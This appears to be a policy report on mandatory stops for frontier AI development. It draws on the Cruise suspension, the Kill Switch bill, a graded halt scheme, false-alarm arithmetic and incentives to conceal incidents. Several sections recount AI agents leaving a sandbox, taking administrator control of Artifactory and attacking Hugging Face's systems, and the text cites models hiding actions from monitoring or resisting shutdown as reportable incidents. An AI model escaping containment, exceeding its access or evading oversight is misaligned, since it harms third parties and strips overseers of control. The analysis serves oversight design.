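Engineers can calculate a reactor's limits in advance because they understand what keeps it safe. Nobody can yet calculate such limits for deception by an AI model. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a reactor's pressure doesn't change because an inspector is present. The nuclear approach could still work for events that are easy to observe, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sandbox that should be offline.

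### Cruise's driverless cars

California has already made one AI company stop. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a vehicle hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and travelled about 20 feet with the pedestrian underneath.

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) met Cruise the next day. The suspension order states that the footage Cruise showed ended at the first stop, and that Cruise didn't mention the second movement (California DMV, 2023). The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, asked for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect.

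The order suspending Cruise's driverless testing permit cites one accident and Cruise's failure to mention the second movement. It states that the cars "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved, and the DMV stopped the tests until it could decide whether the cars were safe. The DMV treated the omission as a separate ground for the suspension because it had made the cars harder to assess.

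California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) goes further and also covers the company's deployment permit. The grounds for suspension include a finding, based on the vehicles' performance, that they were not safe for the public's operation. The suspension had no end date. Cruise had to satisfy the department that it had corrected the problem, and asking for a hearing didn't lift the order. The DMV stopped only the riskiest work, and Cruise could still test cars with a safety driver.

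The case suggests that a state can act on incomplete evidence, but the state took 22 days to do so, 11 of them after the DMV had the full video. Its action also depended on another agency knowing what had happened on a public street. There are no such outside witnesses to a model's behaviour inside a company's data centre, and police can impound a car far more easily than they can stop a training run.

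### Permission first, or a power to stop

In all three cases, the company needed permission before it started. The FDA could have objected to the trial, the NRC issued a licence and the DMV issued permits, so stopping the company mostly means suspending that permission. Frontier developers don't need anyone's approval to train a model, even in New York.

Requiring permission also gives a regulator information before anything goes wrong. The NRC has a safety analysis that describes how a nuclear plant should behave, so it can recognise when it doesn't. An official who first hears of an unreleased AI model from an incident report has nothing to compare the report with.

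A legislature could create a licence for frontier training, as some of the halt plans propose, or give an official the power to order a stop directly. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (Lieu, 2026) takes the second approach. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the federal bill on 23 July (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

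The bill would give large AI companies 15 days to report certain incidents. These include a model hiding its actions from monitoring or interfering with an instruction to shut it down, even if nobody was hurt. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order the company to cut off users or shut the system down, then send inspectors to check. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime.

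The draft bill comes much closer to a conditional halt than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but it has three large gaps. The Secretary "may" give the order but doesn't have to. The bill doesn't set a condition for restarting. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which OpenAI could argue covers the Hugging Face attack. The government could reply that the test stopped being structured once agents were loose on the internet, but a bill about shutting down dangerous AI shouldn't leave that open. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack, which may explain the third gap.

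### A graded scheme

The illustrative scheme below combines parts of these systems. It assumes that a legislature has given some agency the power to inspect a developer's logs and order the developer to stop work.

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Notice within 24 hours | Staff have evidence that a model gained access nobody gave it, or disabled or misled its monitoring, or that someone stole its weights | The developer | It may restart anything it paused itself, unless the agency objects |
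| 2. Independent review within three days of the notice | Every notice | The agency's technical reviewers | They close the case once the developer has explained the event and fixed the fault |
| 3. Stop to the affected run | The fault is still open, or the developer hasn't supplied the evidence in time | A named official at the agency | The official confirms that the fix works |
| 4. Stop across the company | Other runs share the fault, a model escapes again after a restart, or the company hid an important fact | The head of the agency, after a second review team agrees | Outside evaluators test the safeguards, and runs restart one at a time |
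| 5. Referral to national or international authorities | Other developers may share the fault, a model or its weights are beyond the company's reach, or the company defies a stop | The Governor refers the case, and the federal government decides on wider action | The federal government lifts any wider stop, but the company must still meet the condition in step 4 |

Before sending a notice, the developer wouldn't have to decide whether catastrophic risk had increased. If an agent was still active outside its limits, the developer would have to stop it at once, as a reactor operator would, and report afterwards.

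The reviewers are the most important part of the scheme. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four things a government body needs to receive this kind of information: secure handling of secrets, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. The scheme assumes the legal authority to respond, but neither state office has yet had to show that it has the technical competence to evaluate a model.

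Under step 3, the run stops if the developer withholds the logs for three days. If the developer has handed over everything and the reviewers are late, the run should continue, because otherwise an understaffed agency could halt the industry by falling behind.

A company-wide stop should cover only the training and testing of models with similar abilities and access to tools. Customers could keep using released products unless those products had the same fault, much as Cruise was allowed to keep testing with safety drivers.

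Referral is the weakest step. A governor can pass a warning to federal officials, but they would need new powers from Congress to stop several American companies at once. Even the Lieu bill would allow orders only against the company that had the incident.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may lock in bad policies and governments that wait may leave people exposed. Grading the stops eases this dilemma. Stopping one run for a few days is a small mistake if the alarm turns out to be false, so an official can do it on weaker evidence.

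### The Hugging Face attack under this scheme

In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents accessing the internet against the rules. The scheme would have required a notice within a day, and reviewers would have examined the problem by the start of June, more than five weeks before the attack.

If OpenAI had missed that chance and sent its first notice after the 27 June alert, the notice would have been due on 28 June and the review on 1 July. Agents had held administrator control of Artifactory since 26 June, so OpenAI could hardly have shown that it had fixed the fault. An official would have stopped the run by 1 July, ten days before agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. The run actually continued until 4 July.

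OpenAI would also have needed approval to resume cyber evaluations on 7 July. The reviewers would presumably have asked how the agents had been communicating.

The scheme would have helped much less if the reviewers had misread the June alert as badly as OpenAI's on-call staff did. The reviewers might then have closed the case or approved the restart. The agents' renewed access to the internet on 8 July would have counted as a second escape and justified a company-wide stop, but OpenAI's next alert came only on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

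Referral might have helped other companies even then. OpenAI told JFrog about the flaw in Artifactory on 6 July, and an agency with the same information could have asked federal officials to warn other AI developers that used Artifactory.

The triggers fit this attack well partly because they were chosen after it happened. A model that quietly wrote flaws into the code for its successor might do so without gaining unauthorised access or interfering with its monitoring, and the scheme would then miss it.

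### How many alarms would be false?

Most reports of strange behaviour will not be warnings of a disaster, so even a fairly accurate review can produce mostly false alarms. All the numbers in this calculation are invented.

Suppose developers file 100 reports and one describes a true precursor, an early sign of something catastrophic. Suppose also that reviewers flag 90% of true precursors and 10% of harmless events. On average they flag 0.9 true precursors (90% of 1) and 9.9 harmless events (10% of 99), so only about 8% of the flagged reports (0.9 of 10.8) describe a true precursor.

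A second team could check every report that the first team flagged. If it is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, an average of 0.81 true precursors and 0.99 false alarms would remain. This means 45% of alarms would be real, but the chance of missing the true precursor would rise from 10% to 19%.

The second team could instead check the reports that the first team cleared, so that a flag from either team triggers the stop. This almost never misses the precursor, but it nearly doubles the number of false alarms.

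| Rule for raising an alarm | True precursors flagged | Harmless events flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team flags the report | 0.90 | 9.90 | 8% |
| Both teams flag it | 0.81 | 0.99 | 45% |
| Either team flags it | 0.99 | 18.81 | 5% |

With one team, 92% of alarms are false, or about 11 for each real one. Stopping a run on every alarm is still worthwhile if acting on a real warning prevents more than 11 times as much harm as a mistaken stop causes. That is easy to believe when a mistaken stop delays one run by a few days and the danger is a disaster with thousands of deaths. It is harder to believe for a stop across a whole company, so the scheme requires a second team to agree at that step.

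The second review helps this much only if the teams make different mistakes. If both read the same summary from the developer, they may both accept the same misleading explanation. The second team should therefore work from the raw logs and reach its own conclusion before seeing the first team's.

If a wider definition of a reportable incident led developers to file 1,000 reports, and still only one was a true precursor, a single team would raise about 101 alarms, and fewer than 1% of them would be real. A scheme that ties reports to mandatory stops could use a wide definition for short notices, but it would need enough reviewers to read them.

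### The incentive to stay silent

A developer that expects a report to stop its work will be tempted not to file one, or not to look for incidents at all. The current fines do little to discourage this, since a company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mandatory stop to one run would cost a developer $5 million, and that a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being discovered. With a $1 million fine, the expected cost of hiding the incident is $200,000 (20% of $1 million), so the developer saves money by hiding it unless it fears lawsuits or bad publicity. The fine would have to exceed $25 million for reporting to be cheaper.

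The Lieu bill would allow penalties of up to $2 million for each day of a violation, and up to $20 million a day for a company that disobeyed an order to stop. If a missing report counted as a daily violation, the maximum penalty would pass $25 million on the 13th day. But if the chance of discovery were 2% instead of 20%, the penalty would have to exceed $250 million to deter the developer, and it would take over four months to reach that amount. Audits and whistleblower protections, which make discovery more likely, therefore matter as much as the size of the penalty.

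Regulators of drugs and driverless cars have a stronger threat than a fine. The FDA can move to end a company's trials if the company fails to report a serious and unexpected reaction, and Cruise's omission was one of the grounds for suspending its permits. The graded scheme similarly makes concealment a trigger for a company-wide stop. If that stop cost $200 million, a 20% chance of it would cost a developer $40 million on average, compared with $5 million for reporting.

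But harsh penalties for concealment could lead managers to monitor less, because a company can't conceal an incident it never discovered.

A law could be lenient with developers that report promptly, waiving fines and stopping only the affected training run. The Lieu bill would require officials to consider voluntary disclosure when setting a penalty. The drug rules also say that filing a safety report isn't an admission that the drug caused the harm, and an AI law could copy that provision almost word for word.

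Kolt and colleagues suggest a different reward: only developers that contribute safety information would receive it from others. A company that reported how its agents had escaped would learn about weaknesses its competitors had found, and might avoid an expensive accident. This would probably appeal most to smaller developers, because a company with the most advanced models may expect to share more useful information than it receives.

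Leniency for prompt reporting can't include excusing a developer from the stop. If a prompt report always let a dangerous run continue, the scheme would defeat its purpose of halting dangerous development.

**Required monitoring** is the best remedy for developers that prefer not to look for incidents. Nuclear operators must test, calibrate and inspect their equipment to confirm that the plant is within its limits, so skipping the checks breaks the rules even if the reactor is fine. An AI law could require developers to monitor specified tests and training runs continuously and keep the logs. Inspectors could then test the monitoring by staging a harmless escape without warning the security team. If nobody noticed, the developer would have to fix its monitoring before continuing the run.

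Required monitoring should come first, because without it the other two remedies would mostly affect companies that were already monitoring for incidents. Companies would still have an incentive to argue that a particular event fell outside the definition, which is another reason to base the triggers on events an outsider can verify.

### The September pacing proposal

The legislators who wrote the three state laws have also asked AI companies to slow down together. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", which the leading AI companies would negotiate jointly and outsiders could verify. The other signatories are Scott Wiener of California and Daniel Didech and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois. The statement is dated 3 September, and the legislators announced it the next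 day (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026).

The proposal responds to a problem with stopping one company at a time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view in the industry that progress may soon have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing alone. As of July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories believe these tools don't yet exist.

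Bores and his co-signatories don't name any trigger. They call the recent incidents a "warning shot" and want the companies to begin slowing down immediately, so in their view the evidence is already sufficient. The arrangement would end once progress on alignment and safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the race to build more capable systems, but they don't explain how anyone would measure that, who would decide, or how much slower the companies should go in the meantime. They also don't mention using the incident reports that their own laws require.

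The lack of a trigger is understandable in a one-page appeal, especially since the companies would have to negotiate the details. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* stresses that the pact wouldn't replace government action. Still, without a trigger, the companies could all agree to pace themselves and then disagree about whether a particular event required them to act.

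An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, would have developers pause if tests found dangerous capabilities in their models. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". This trigger could work before any incident happened. But "sufficiently" doesn't specify a threshold, and a company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to set one slightly above what the model can do.

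The companies could also agree that if outside verifiers confirmed an escape at one of them, the others would have a few days to check for the same fault and would pause similar work if they couldn't rule it out. The company that reported the incident would lose less ground to its competitors. But every company would have a reason to hope that the others wouldn't report their incidents, so the verifiers would need direct access to logs.

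AI companies may find it easier to agree on a slowdown than to carry one out. Huamani and Chan (2026) report in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that by mid-September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had all said AI development needed to slow down. They list competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and opposition from President Trump as obstacles to a joint slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI had postponed its sale beyond 2026 while it worked on safety. The legislators' statement sets no penalty for leaving the pact, so a company could join in September and withdraw the first time it had to stop.
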